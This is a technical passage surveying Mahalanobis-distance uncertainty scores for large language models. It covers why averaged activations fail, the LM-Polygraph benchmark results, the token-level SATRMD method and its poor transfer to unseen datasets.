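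Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only −0.05 with BLEU on both familiar and unfamiliar text. Darrin and colleagues partly attribute this weak correlation to the single Gaussian, because the encoder vectors in their plots formed several clusters.

### Later tests on larger models

All these results come from models that are small and old by current standards. The closest later checks used decoder-only models, which read the prompt and write the answer with the same network. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) tested two such models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, one dataset at a time, so differences between sources could not help. The PRR values, with word overlap with a reference as the measure of quality, were:

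| Task | Vicuna, MD | Vicuna, RMD | Vicuna, sequence probability | LLaMA-2, MD | LLaMA-2, RMD | LLaMA-2, sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| BBC summaries | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| German to English | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| French to English | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

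Except for RMD on LLaMA-2's French translations, the distances ranked outputs at best slightly better than chance. The near-zero result for output RMD on PEGASUS's BBC summaries therefore seems typical of familiar text. *LM-Polygraph* gives the usual explanation, that these scores cannot detect ambiguous in-domain inputs.

RMD did no better in the later benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, where its PRR ranged from −0.14 to 0.14 across seven bands of output length. Poor covariance estimates may be part of the reason. The benchmark reserved 1,000 training examples per dataset for methods that need them, while Mistral 7B has 4,096 features, so the covariance matrix has no inverse unless the software adjusts it.

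Detection may also be harder with general-purpose models, because what counts as unfamiliar is less clear. Darrin and colleagues used BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, to translate sentences into English, and treated German as OOD because the model's developers had not deliberately included it in the training data. The distance separated German from the model's known languages with an AUROC of only 0.66.

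## How language-model activations break the Gaussian assumptions

With PEGASUS, Mahalanobis distances could distinguish BBC articles from chats, but they have mostly failed to rank the answers of larger, decoder-only models. This may be partly because these models' activations differ from a single Gaussian in several ways.

### What a decoder-only model computes

A decoder-only model keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the steps for the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral:

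1. A lookup table turns each token into a starting vector h with d features.
2. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from the token itself and earlier tokens, never from later ones. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately.
3. Each block reads a copy of h rescaled to length √d and adds its output to the original, so that h becomes h + F(√d h/‖h‖), where F is the block's calculation.
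4. After the last layer, the model rescales h once more and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors of 4,096 features each. Distance methods use the running sum h, usually at one layer.

### No usable classes

A language model's last step is a classification, with the next token as the class. As with image classifiers, one could fit a mean for every token in the vocabulary and share one covariance matrix among them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this would take 128,256 means, or 525 million numbers. Many tokens are so rare that even a large reference set would contain only a few examples of each.

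The classes would also overlap heavily. After "The film was", the next word could be "good", "long" or "French", so almost the same vector can belong to all three classes. A small distance to the nearest mean also would not guarantee that an answer is correct. If a model wrongly outputs "Lyon" as the capital of France, its vector may still be typical of those that precede "Lyon".

Most methods therefore fit one Gaussian to all activations, mixing different kinds of token, positions in the text and topics. Such a fit can assign the smallest distances to the nearly empty space between clusters. In the earlier example with class means at −3 and +3, the overall mean is 0, so a vector at 0 has a distance of zero along that axis, although very few familiar vectors lie there.

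### A few enormous activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in the hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. They count an entry as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. The sizes below are absolute values from one hidden state of each model.

| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median | Tokens affected |
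|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | The first token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | The first token, delimiters, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

In each model the massive values always occur in the same two features, and they hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The model needs these values, but their variation between texts hardly affects its accuracy. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive values with their averages, mean accuracy on five test sets was 68.94%, compared with 68.95% before. When they set the values to zero, accuracy fell to 36.75%.

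Covariance scaling keeps massive activations from dominating the distance, but it also hides unusual values that ordinary tokens have in the same features. Suppose one token in 500 has the value 2,557 in some feature, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rare token raises the feature's overall mean to 5.1 and its standard deviation to 114. An ordinary token at 1.5, three standard deviations from the mean of ordinary tokens, then adds about 0.001 to the squared distance instead of 9. The loss is small in a model with thousands of features, because the massive values keep nearly fixed ratios to one another and so lie along little more than one direction.

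Dividing each vector by its length gives the affected tokens the same length as the others, but they still form a tight cluster of their own. Dropping those tokens works better and loses little. In models like Mixtral, dropping only the first token is not enough, so it is safer to drop every token with a massive entry.

The massive values also depend on the layer. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, one or two early blocks add them and one or a few late blocks cancel them. In Llama 3 8B, the last block cancels them. The values are therefore present in vectors from the middle layers but mostly absent from the model's final vectors.

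### The first token

The first token can attend only to itself. If a tokenizer starts every text with the same special marker, as Llama 3.1's does, the marker's vector at a given layer is the same for every text. That vector carries no information about the input, but it can dominate an average over tokens.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measured how much longer the first token's vector is than those of other tokens. The ratio peaked at 310 in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and at 11 in Gemma 3 12B. The paper also averaged the token vectors of 10,000 passages and measured how similar the averages stay from layer to layer. Gemma 3 12B was the only one of sixteen models whose similarity fell below a theoretical reference value. It was no longer an exception when the first token was left out, or when all token vectors were given the same length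 before averaging. The paper's measure uses the same kind of average as a Mahalanobis distance, though it is not one itself.

When a Mahalanobis distance is computed on activations averaged over a text, the first token can make that average depend heavily on the text's length. If the first token has a value of 2,557 in one feature, it contributes about 51 to the average of a 50-token text and 256 to that of a 10-token text. If all the reference texts had 50 tokens, the average would have a standard deviation of only about 3 in that feature, and the shorter text would lie more than 70 standard deviations away. Dropping the first token removes the problem completely when that token is a fixed marker. Qwen3-4B has no such marker, but *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the activation vector of its token with massive activations still points in nearly the same direction for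 different inputs, so dropping that token also loses little information.

### Crowding into a narrow cone

Researchers often describe language-model activations as lying in a narrow cone, meaning that even vectors of unrelated tokens point in similar directions. A large mean alone can produce this. If the mean vector has length 3 and the total variance around it is 1, the typical cosine similarity between two vectors is about 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. After subtracting the mean, it is about zero. The Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, so a cone caused by a large mean doesn't affect it.

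Activations within a single text share a component that subtracting one overall mean does not remove. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found this component in five models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, and found that it grows with depth. Covariance scaling and dropping a few tokens do not remove it either. Removing it would be undesirable for OOD detection, since it probably includes information about the text's topic.

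### Lengths that grow with depth

Each block adds to the running sum, so the vectors tend to get longer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that they grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B over the layers it analysed.

Fitting a separate Gaussian to each layer corrects exactly for the growth in vector length across layers, because the covariance rescales with the vectors. The growth is a problem only for methods that mix layers. If a method averages each token's vectors across layers before fitting, a layer with vectors four times as long contributes four times as much to the average.

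Differences in length within a layer are harder to judge. The model rescales its final vector before computing next-token probabilities, so h and 2h give the same probabilities. But if the reference mean is near zero, 2h has about four times the squared distance. This favors dividing each vector by its length, at least at the last layer. In earlier layers, length has some effect on later processing. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same update turns a short vector much further than a long one.

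### Why short texts look unfamiliar

Averaging the token vectors creates a distortion of its own. If tokens vary independently with covariance Σ, the average of T tokens has covariance Σ/T. A Gaussian fitted to averages of T₀ tokens then has covariance Σ/T₀, and the expected distance of a T-token text is

E[MD] = tr((Σ/T₀)⁻¹ (Σ/T)) = d × T₀/T

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a fit on 50-token texts, a familiar 10-token text has an expected distance of 5d. For 4,096 features this is 20,480 instead of 4,096, while the distances of 50-token texts have a standard deviation of only about 91. A 200-token text has an expected distance of 1,024, so a long text could be quite unusual and still score as more familiar than the reference texts.

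Mixing lengths in the reference set does not help much. If half the texts have 10 tokens and half have 50, the expected distances are 1.67d and 0.33d, which is still a ratio of five. Ranking answers by such a score tends to reject short ones first. Sequence probability has the opposite bias, because each extra token can only lower the product of token probabilities.

### What dependence between tokens changes

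Real tokens are not independent. Cagnetta and Acevedo centred the activations, scaled them to an average squared length of 1, and averaged the dot product between pairs of tokens at each separation in the text. This average would be zero if the tokens were independent. In the models they tested, it fell slowly with separation and levelled off above zero. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, only the constant part remained, which comes from each text having its own mean.

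These two kinds of dependence affect the length bias very differently. Let ρ(k) be the correlation between tokens k places apart. The variance of an average of T tokens is then the independent value multiplied by

1 + 2 × (sum over k from 1 to T − 1 of (1 − k/T) ρ(k))

Suppose neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with every further step. The variance of a 10-token average is then 2.6 times what it would be if the tokens were independent, and the variance of a 50-token average is 2.9 times. The ratio of the two variances only falls from 5 to about 4.5, so short-range dependence leaves most of the length bias in place.

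A component common to the whole text has a much larger effect, because averaging does not shrink it. If it accounts for a share r of the variance in every direction, the ratio is (r + (1 − r)/10) / (r + (1 − r)/50):

| Share of variance common to the whole text | Expected distance of 10-token texts, relative to 50-token texts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 |
| 1% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.1 |

The share will differ between directions, and the Mahalanobis distance weights all directions equally. If the share is 50% in half the directions and zero in the rest, the overall ratio is still about 3. The dependence may also change along a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) checks this by comparing tokens 5 to 20 places apart at evenly spaced points. If it does change, no single correction for length will be right everywhere.

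Dependence between token vectors from the same text also reduces the effective sample size. A fit on 100,000 token vectors from 500 texts has only 500 independent examples of any property that stays constant within a text.

None of the three usual corrections removes the length bias. A single covariance matrix cannot fit texts of all lengths. Dividing each averaged vector by its norm does little if a common mean makes up most of each vector, because short and long texts then have vectors with nearly the same norm but still scatter differently around the mean. Dropping a few tokens does not change the bias. Fitting a separate Gaussian for each range of text lengths would address it, as would computing a distance for each token and then averaging the distances.

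### Which data count as familiar

For an image classifier, an input is familiar if it resembles the training set. People outside the developer have no comparable reference set they can use for a general-purpose language model. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, note that pretraining data are extremely large and usually unpublished. They add that access to the data would not solve the problem, because a model probably does badly on some of the tasks in its own pretraining data.

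Any substitute reference set changes what the distance measures. If its examples come from one task's training set, the distance measures how much an input differs from that task. With a reference set of medical questions, a question about the capital of Mongolia is far away even though the model very likely knows the answer, while one about an obscure drug may be close despite the model never having learned the answer.

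General web text is closer to the model's training data, but it covers so much that few inputs would stand out from it. It also includes many subjects on which the model is unreliable.

Vazhentsev and colleagues use only the model's good answers to training questions as reference data. An output then counts as familiar if it resembles what the model produces when it is right, which is closer to what a user wants to know. Selecting these answers requires a correct answer or a quality score for every reference question, so the method no longer relies only on distance from familiar data. The selection consistently improved their token-level distances. The largest gains in PRR, 0.2 to 0.3, were on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

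### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues ran the most detailed test of distances on averaged activations. They used two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. For each output, they averaged the last hidden states of the generated tokens and measured the distance to the mean of the task's reference examples.

The benchmark has four question-answering tasks: questions about a passage (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8k). The other tasks are summarizing BBC articles and two translation tasks. The quality measure for MMLU and GSM8k was accuracy. The table uses COMET, a learned metric, for translation and AlignScore, which rates factual agreement between texts, for CoQA, TriviaQA and summarization. PRR covers rejection rates up to 50%.

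| Task | Mistral, MD | Mistral, RMD | Mistral, sequence probability | Stable LM, MD | Stable LM, RMD | Stable LM, sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| MMLU | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| GSM8k | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| BBC summaries | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
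| French to English | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| German to English | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

On five of the seven tasks, the distances performed close to random or slightly worse, while sequence probability was clearly useful. The summaries are a poor test of any score because there were few good ones to rank above the bad ones. Their average AlignScore was only 0.07 for Mistral and 0.03 for Stable LM.

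GSM8k is the exception, and Vazhentsev and colleagues found the same with two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One possible reason is that averages over long texts are more stable, and GSM8k's reference solutions average 129 tokens, against three or four in the other question-answering tasks. Wrong solutions may also contain unusual text. Neither explanation has been tested.

The hybrid score HUQ, which combines distance with a probability-based score, did well in the benchmark, but distance contributed little to most of its results. On CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, its PRR was within 0.01 of perplexity's for both models. It clearly beat perplexity only on GSM8k, by 0.48 to 0.31 for Mistral and 0.50 to 0.43 for Stable LM. It also beat sequence probability on that dataset, narrowly for Mistral and by 0.15 for Stable LM.

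The choice of quality measure can reverse a result. In the earlier tests in *LM-Polygraph*, the plain distance had a PRR of 0.31 on LLaMA-2's answers to bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, with word overlap as the quality measure. With BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, the PRR was −0.30.

### Measured causes and plausible ones

Vazhentsev and colleagues provide the best evidence on why averaged activations do badly. They compared distances on averages with distances on individual tokens, layer by layer, on eleven datasets. The averages gave a PRR near or below zero in most cases. Using inner layers did not help, so a bad choice of layer is not the cause. Token-level distances did better on every dataset except SamSum, a collection of chat summaries, where all versions performed similarly.

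The comparison therefore shows that averaging is a cause, but not what exactly is wrong with it, because switching to token vectors changes several things at once. It removes the length bias and the dilution of local errors, and it also gives the fit many more vectors. A thousand 30-token answers yield 30,000 token vectors but only a thousand averages.

The number of examples could matter a great deal in the benchmark, because 1,000 reference outputs leave at least 3,097 of Mistral's 4,096 directions with no variance. A pseudo-inverse ignores these directions, whereas adding a small constant to the covariance matrix's diagonal gives them very large weight. Refitting with 40,000 outputs would show how much of the failure comes from having too few examples.

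Length bias is a plausible cause of the negative PRR on TriviaQA. Its reference answers average about four tokens, and under independence a two-token answer has three times the expected distance of a six-token one. If short answers are more often right, rejecting the answers with the largest distances would discard correct ones first. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the distances also failed on MMLU, where the multiple-choice answers hardly differ in length. In the pooled results, Mahalanobis distance also did badly within most length bands, though those bands mixed different tasks.

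MMLU would be a good test of the effect of missing classes, because its answers fall into four natural classes, the options A to D. A single Gaussian mixes them, so the distance may partly reflect which letter the model chose, and it would be easy to fit one mean per letter instead.

Massive activations are an unlikely cause in this benchmark. Vashurin and colleagues used the last hidden state, where the model has mostly cancelled the massive values. They also averaged over only the generated tokens, which leaves out the first token of the prompt.

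Finally, the reference examples come from the same task as the test questions, so few inputs may be unfamiliar in the sense that the distance measures. If this is the main cause, a better covariance estimate would describe the reference data more accurately but would not improve the ranking of answers.

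## Scoring each generated token in large language models

The score does badly with large language models partly because it averages an answer's token vectors before measuring distance. In 2025 Vazhentsev and colleagues instead measured the distance of every generated token and then averaged the distances. They also fitted the reference Gaussians to good answers only and trained a regression to predict quality from the distances. The resulting score did far better than earlier distance scores on new questions from its training datasets, but it lost much of that advantage on other datasets.

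### The procedure

The method needs prompts from the task at hand and a way to grade the model's answers, such as comparing them with reference answers.

1. Have the model answer every training prompt, and give each answer a quality score.
2. Divide the prompts into two parts, A and B.
3. In part A, keep only the answers whose quality exceeds a threshold. At each layer, fit a mean μ and a covariance Σ to the vectors of all the tokens in those answers.
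4. For each answer in part B, good or bad, compute the distance of every generated token at every layer, then average over the tokens. The answer now has one score per layer.
5. Reduce the layer scores to their first ten principal components.
6. Train a linear regression on part B to predict the negative of the quality score from those ten numbers.
7. Refit the means and covariances on the good answers from both parts, leaving the regression as it is.

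The regression's output for a new answer is the uncertainty score, which Vazhentsev and colleagues call SATMD (supervised average token-level Mahalanobis distance). A variant, SATRMD, uses the relative distance, with a background Gaussian fitted to the tokens the model generates for a broad set of other prompts. The regression in either version can also use the answer's sequence probability as an eleventh input.

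Step 5 is included because neighbouring layers give nearly the same score. If two inputs are equal, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same prediction as weights of 101 and −99, so a regression can end up with extreme weights by chance. Those weights magnify small differences between the layers in new data. Ten or twenty components worked best on most datasets, and results hardly changed with more than five.

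### Two parts and a final refit

Splitting the data into two parts keeps the regression from training on distances that are too small. New tokens lie further from a fitted Gaussian than the tokens used to fit it, especially when the sample is small. Suppose a task has 5,000 training questions with four-token answers, half of them right, and parts A and B are the same size. Part A then contains 5,000 token vectors from right answers, each with the 4,096 features of Llama 3.1 8B. By the earlier sample-size formula, the distances of new tokens from right answers average about 5.5 times the number of features.

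The final refit doubles the sample to 10,000 vectors, which lowers that factor to 1.7, but the regression weights are still fitted to the larger distances. If the distances at every layer shrink by the same factor, a score based on distance alone still ranks answers in the same order. But if the regression also uses sequence probability, distance loses more than two thirds of its influence. The refit may still be worthwhile because it makes the Gaussians more accurate, but comparing results with and without it would be sensible for tasks with short answers.

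### Averaging distances instead of vectors

The two orders of averaging are related by a simple identity. Take a text of T tokens with vectors h₁, …, h_T at some layer. Let h̄ be their average, and let S be their scatter within the text, the average of (h_t − h̄)(h_t − h̄)ᵀ over the tokens. Then

average of MD(h_t) over the tokens = MD(h̄) + tr(Σ⁻¹S)

To prove it, write h_t − μ as (h̄ − μ) + (h_t − h̄) and multiply out the distance:

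MD(h_t) = MD(h̄) + 2(h̄ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h_t − h̄) + (h_t − h̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h_t − h̄)

The deviations h_t − h̄ add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes when we average over the tokens. The last term equals tr(Σ⁻¹(h_t − h̄)(h_t − h̄)ᵀ), and its average is tr(Σ⁻¹S).

For example, a text might have two tokens at +3 and −3 on a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The tokens average to 0, so the averaged vector has a squared distance of 0 and looks typical. Each token has a squared distance of 9, so the average of their squared distances is also 9, all of it from the scatter term.

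Both sides of the identity use the same Gaussian, fitted to single tokens. Earlier methods fitted a Gaussian to averaged vectors, which vary less. Fully comparing the two scores requires an assumption about how tokens vary. Suppose token vectors are independent and Gaussian with 4,096 features, and every text has 50 tokens. The distance of an averaged vector in the earlier methods then has a standard deviation of about 91, while the average of 50 token distances has a standard deviation of about 13. The table shows the average rise in each score when tokens shift along one direction in which their variance is normally 1.

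| Shift | Distance of the averaged vector | Average of the token distances |
|---|---|---|
| One token, by 10 | +2 (0.02 standard deviations) | +2 (0.16 standard deviations) |
| All 50 tokens, by 1 | +50 (0.55 standard deviations) | +1 (0.08 standard deviations) |

Token distances are about seven times as sensitive as averaged vectors to a single odd token, but only about one-seventh as sensitive to a shift of the whole text. This fits the experimental results fairly well, since averaged vectors were good at detecting new sources, and a new source or topic shifts the whole text. A wrong name or number may affect only a few tokens. The factor of seven is only a rough guide because real tokens in a text are not independent.

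Token distances also remove most of the length bias. In this example, each familiar token has an expected distance of 4,096, so their average does too, however many there are. Short answers still have noisier scores, with a standard deviation of 45 for a four-token answer.

### From a novelty score to a predictor of quality

When the reference set consists of good answers, a small distance means that a token resembles those the model produces when it is right. The selection is coarse because it keeps or drops whole answers. If an otherwise good answer contains a wrong year, the vector for that year is included in the fit with the rest. Most tokens in a wrong answer are also ordinary words that appear in right answers.

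On five datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues counted an answer as good if it matched the reference exactly. On the others, they required an AlignScore above 0.3. Changing this threshold made little difference on most datasets, but 0.3 was clearly better than 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8 on MedQUAD. They explain that a low threshold admits tokens from wrong answers and a high one discards too many useful tokens.

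The regression can also give a layer a negative weight, which helps when a smaller distance at that layer is evidence of a mistake. Suppose right answers have an average distance of 4,100 at layer 10 and 4,200 at layer 30, while wrong answers have 4,300 and 4,000. Adding the two distances gives 8,300 in both cases, but subtracting the layer 30 distance from the layer 10 distance gives −100 for right answers and 300 for wrong ones.

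The output is therefore a supervised prediction of quality, with distances as its inputs. An answer can be far from the reference data at some layers and still get a low uncertainty score. The regression will also use anything that correlates with quality in its training data. If most refusals to answer count as wrong in one dataset, it can learn to predict low quality from distances typical of refusals. Those predictions would be misleading on a dataset where declining to answer is often correct.

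### Tests on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three summarization and eight question-answering datasets, using 408 to 5,000 training examples per dataset. Distances on averaged vectors mostly failed, and even on GSM8k they did not beat sequence probability. Token distances without the regression did better on nearly every dataset and usually worked best at the middle layers.

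The table shows the full method with the relative distance. The quality measure is accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and AlignScore for the other datasets. PubMedQA contains biomedical research questions, and SciQ contains science exam questions. These PRR values cover all rejection rates, unlike those from the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

| Dataset | Llama, sequence probability | Llama, SATRMD | Llama, both | Gemma, sequence probability | Gemma, SATRMD | Gemma, both |
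|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summaries | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 | −0.139 | 0.239 | 0.273 |
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.246 | 0.282 | 0.362 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| PubMedQA | −0.011 | 0.213 | 0.202 | −0.214 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | −0.071 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.187 | 0.293 | 0.368 |
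| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.425 | 0.550 | 0.669 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.475 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.588 | 0.607 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.772 | 0.450 | 0.790 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.537 | 0.769 |

SATRMD with sequence probability had the best mean rank of the fourteen methods in the main comparison, 2.94 on Llama and 3.31 on Gemma, compared with 7.81 and 8.81 for sequence probability alone. The best method from outside the paper was SAPLMA, a small neural network that predicts correctness from a model's activations, with mean ranks of 5.50 and 5.19. Mean rank does not reflect the size of each difference, and five of the datasets count twice, once graded with AlignScore and once with word overlap.

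Sequence probability is also a weak baseline when answers vary in length. Perplexity corrects for length and sometimes does as well as Mahalanobis-based scores. With word overlap as the quality measure, sequence probability had a PRR of −0.389 on Gemma's MedQUAD answers, while perplexity reached 0.757, better than the 0.711 for SATRMD with probability. With AlignScore as the quality measure, though, perplexity's PRR on the same answers was only 0.321.

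### What sequence probability contributes

On TriviaQA, adding sequence probability to SATRMD raised its PRR with Llama from 0.394 to 0.702. Sequence probability alone scored 0.687, so the distances added almost nothing, and the same was true with Gemma. On CoQA and SciQ, the combination did worse than sequence probability alone with both models.

Probability and SATRMD complement each other most clearly on MMLU with Llama, where their PRRs were 0.405 and 0.504 separately and 0.816 combined. On Gemma, the combination was slightly worse than probability alone, so the benefit may depend on the model. Averaged over the two models, the distances added most on the BBC summaries and the two medical datasets, where the distances alone beat probability by a wide margin.

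Combining scores does not always help. On SciQ with Llama, adding sequence probability to the version with plain distances lowered its PRR from 0.385 to 0.178. Nothing in the method obviously explains why combining two useful scores would reduce the PRR so much.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also combined SATRMD with sequence probability through HUQ, the rank-based hybrid from their work on classifiers. HUQ was better on SciQ, with a PRR of 0.653 on Llama. On CoQA its PRR was 0.450, the same as for probability alone, which suggests that distance had almost no effect after tuning. HUQ was designed to identify familiar inputs by distance, but SATRMD gives it a prediction of quality instead, so the answers it treats as familiar are those the regression predicts will be good.

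### Where the method loses

The weakest results came from CNN/Daily Mail summaries. On Llama, SATRMD with probability had a PRR of 0.016, compared with 0.242 for perplexity. On TriviaQA, two methods that sample several answers and compare them did slightly better than this combination, with PRRs of 0.714 and 0.710.

The relative distance is not a safe default either, although the paper describes its benefit as consistent. For Gemma on MedQUAD, subtracting the background raised the PRR of the distance-only score from −0.027 to 0.479. But on MMLU it lowered the PRR from 0.623 to 0.504 with Llama and from 0.657 to 0.537 with Gemma. Both versions use the same regression and mostly the same data, so comparing them on held-out answers takes little extra work.

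On most datasets other than SamSum and MedQUAD, training on 200 to 500 examples gave results only slightly worse than training on 2,000 to 5,000. But if the Gaussians were fitted to equally small sets, some of the fits are unreliable. MMLU answers have at most three tokens, so 200 answers supply at most 600 vectors for thousands of features, and the covariance matrix can't be inverted without some adjustment.

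### Claims inside long answers

A long answer can contain many claims, only some of them false. Vazhentsev and colleagues scored individual claims in texts from Mistral 7B Instruct to find the false ones. They compared SATRMD with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), a score based on the model's token probabilities.

| Score | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim | 0.620 | 0.271 |
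| SAPLMA | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| SATRMD with CCP | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| HUQ with SATRMD | 0.750 | 0.410 |

SATRMD alone barely beat the probability of the claim and did clearly worse than CCP. Combining distance with probability again gave the best results, but improved AUROC over CCP by at most 0.034. These results are weaker than one might expect from a method that scores each token, since a false word should affect the score of a short claim more than that of a longer text.

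### Time and memory

The full method needs only one generated answer. On Llama it added 5.3% to the running time with HUQ and 7.6% with probability as an input to the regression. Methods that sampled five answers added 315% to 700%. But SAPLMA added only 0.04%, and *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) reports 0.1% to 0.8% for TAD, a method based on attention weights.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has 16.8 million entries, so 32 layers need about 537 million. The relative distance doubles this to 1.07 billion, more than an eighth of the number of parameters in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the matrices are symmetric, storing only half of each would halve the total.

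### Datasets the regression has not seen

To test transfer, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the method on 400 examples from each of ten datasets and tested it on the eleventh. The table compares the method's PRR on Llama after this training with its PRR after training on examples from the test dataset.

| Test dataset | Sequence probability | SATRMD with probability, own data | SATRMD with probability, other data | HUQ, own data | HUQ, other data |
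|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

On TruthfulQA, the regression with probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below probability alone. It also fell below probability on MedQUAD. HUQ did better and had the best mean rank of the methods tested. On SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, it scored within about 0.01 of sequence probability, so the distances did no harm but no longer helped. Surprisingly, HUQ did better on MMLU with training data from the other ten datasets than with MMLU's own.

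### A retest under larger shifts

Holding out one dataset from a varied collection is an easy test, since the remaining ten may include a similar one. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with the same two models and added three harder tests. They always used 1,800 training examples, taken from the test dataset itself, a range of other datasets, a single other dataset for the same task, or one or several datasets for a different task. The table shows Llama's average PRR on SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, three datasets with short answers.

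| Training data | Sequence probability | SATRMD | SATRMD with probability | HUQ with SATRMD | SAPLMA, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Range of other datasets | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.57 | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.26 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
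| One dataset, different task | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Sequence probability needs no training, so it stays at 0.57 throughout. HUQ's advantage disappears in the harder tests. With training data from a single other question-answering dataset, it ranked answers slightly worse than chance. Across both models, only one trained score beat probability on short answers from unseen data. HUQ with plain distances reached 0.59 on Llama after training on the range of other datasets, but the lead is too small to mean much because these are single runs.

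Long outputs were even harder to score. On PubMedQA and the two news summarization datasets, SATRMD's PRR with Llama was only 0.16, half of SAPLMA's 0.32, even after training on the same dataset. On unseen data, no score did much better than chance.

SAPLMA's results also help explain why Mahalanobis distance fails on averaged token vectors. In these tests, SAPLMA takes the average of an answer's token vectors as its input, and it predicted quality well on familiar datasets, so the average still contains information about correctness. Mahalanobis distance fails to extract this information because it weights directions only by their variance, regardless of how relevant they are to correctness.

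Stacey and colleagues found that activations still contain information about whether an answer is right after the dataset shifts, because networks trained separately on each dataset still work. But the directions that separate right from wrong answers in one dataset do not separate them in another, so a regression on distances and a network on activations both transfer poorly to new datasets.

### Distance as a warning about the predictor

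Their remedy gives distance back its original job. Hybrid Back-Off combines SAPLMA with sequence probability and uses the Mahalanobis distance only to decide how much to trust SAPLMA. Let R be the share of training examples that lie closer to the mean than the new answer does. The weight on sequence probability is

R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise

and SAPLMA gets the rest. An answer with an R of 0.2 thus gets 70% of its score from probability and 30% from SAPLMA. An answer further out than half the training examples gets all of it from probability. Both scores enter as ranks, to put them on the same scale.

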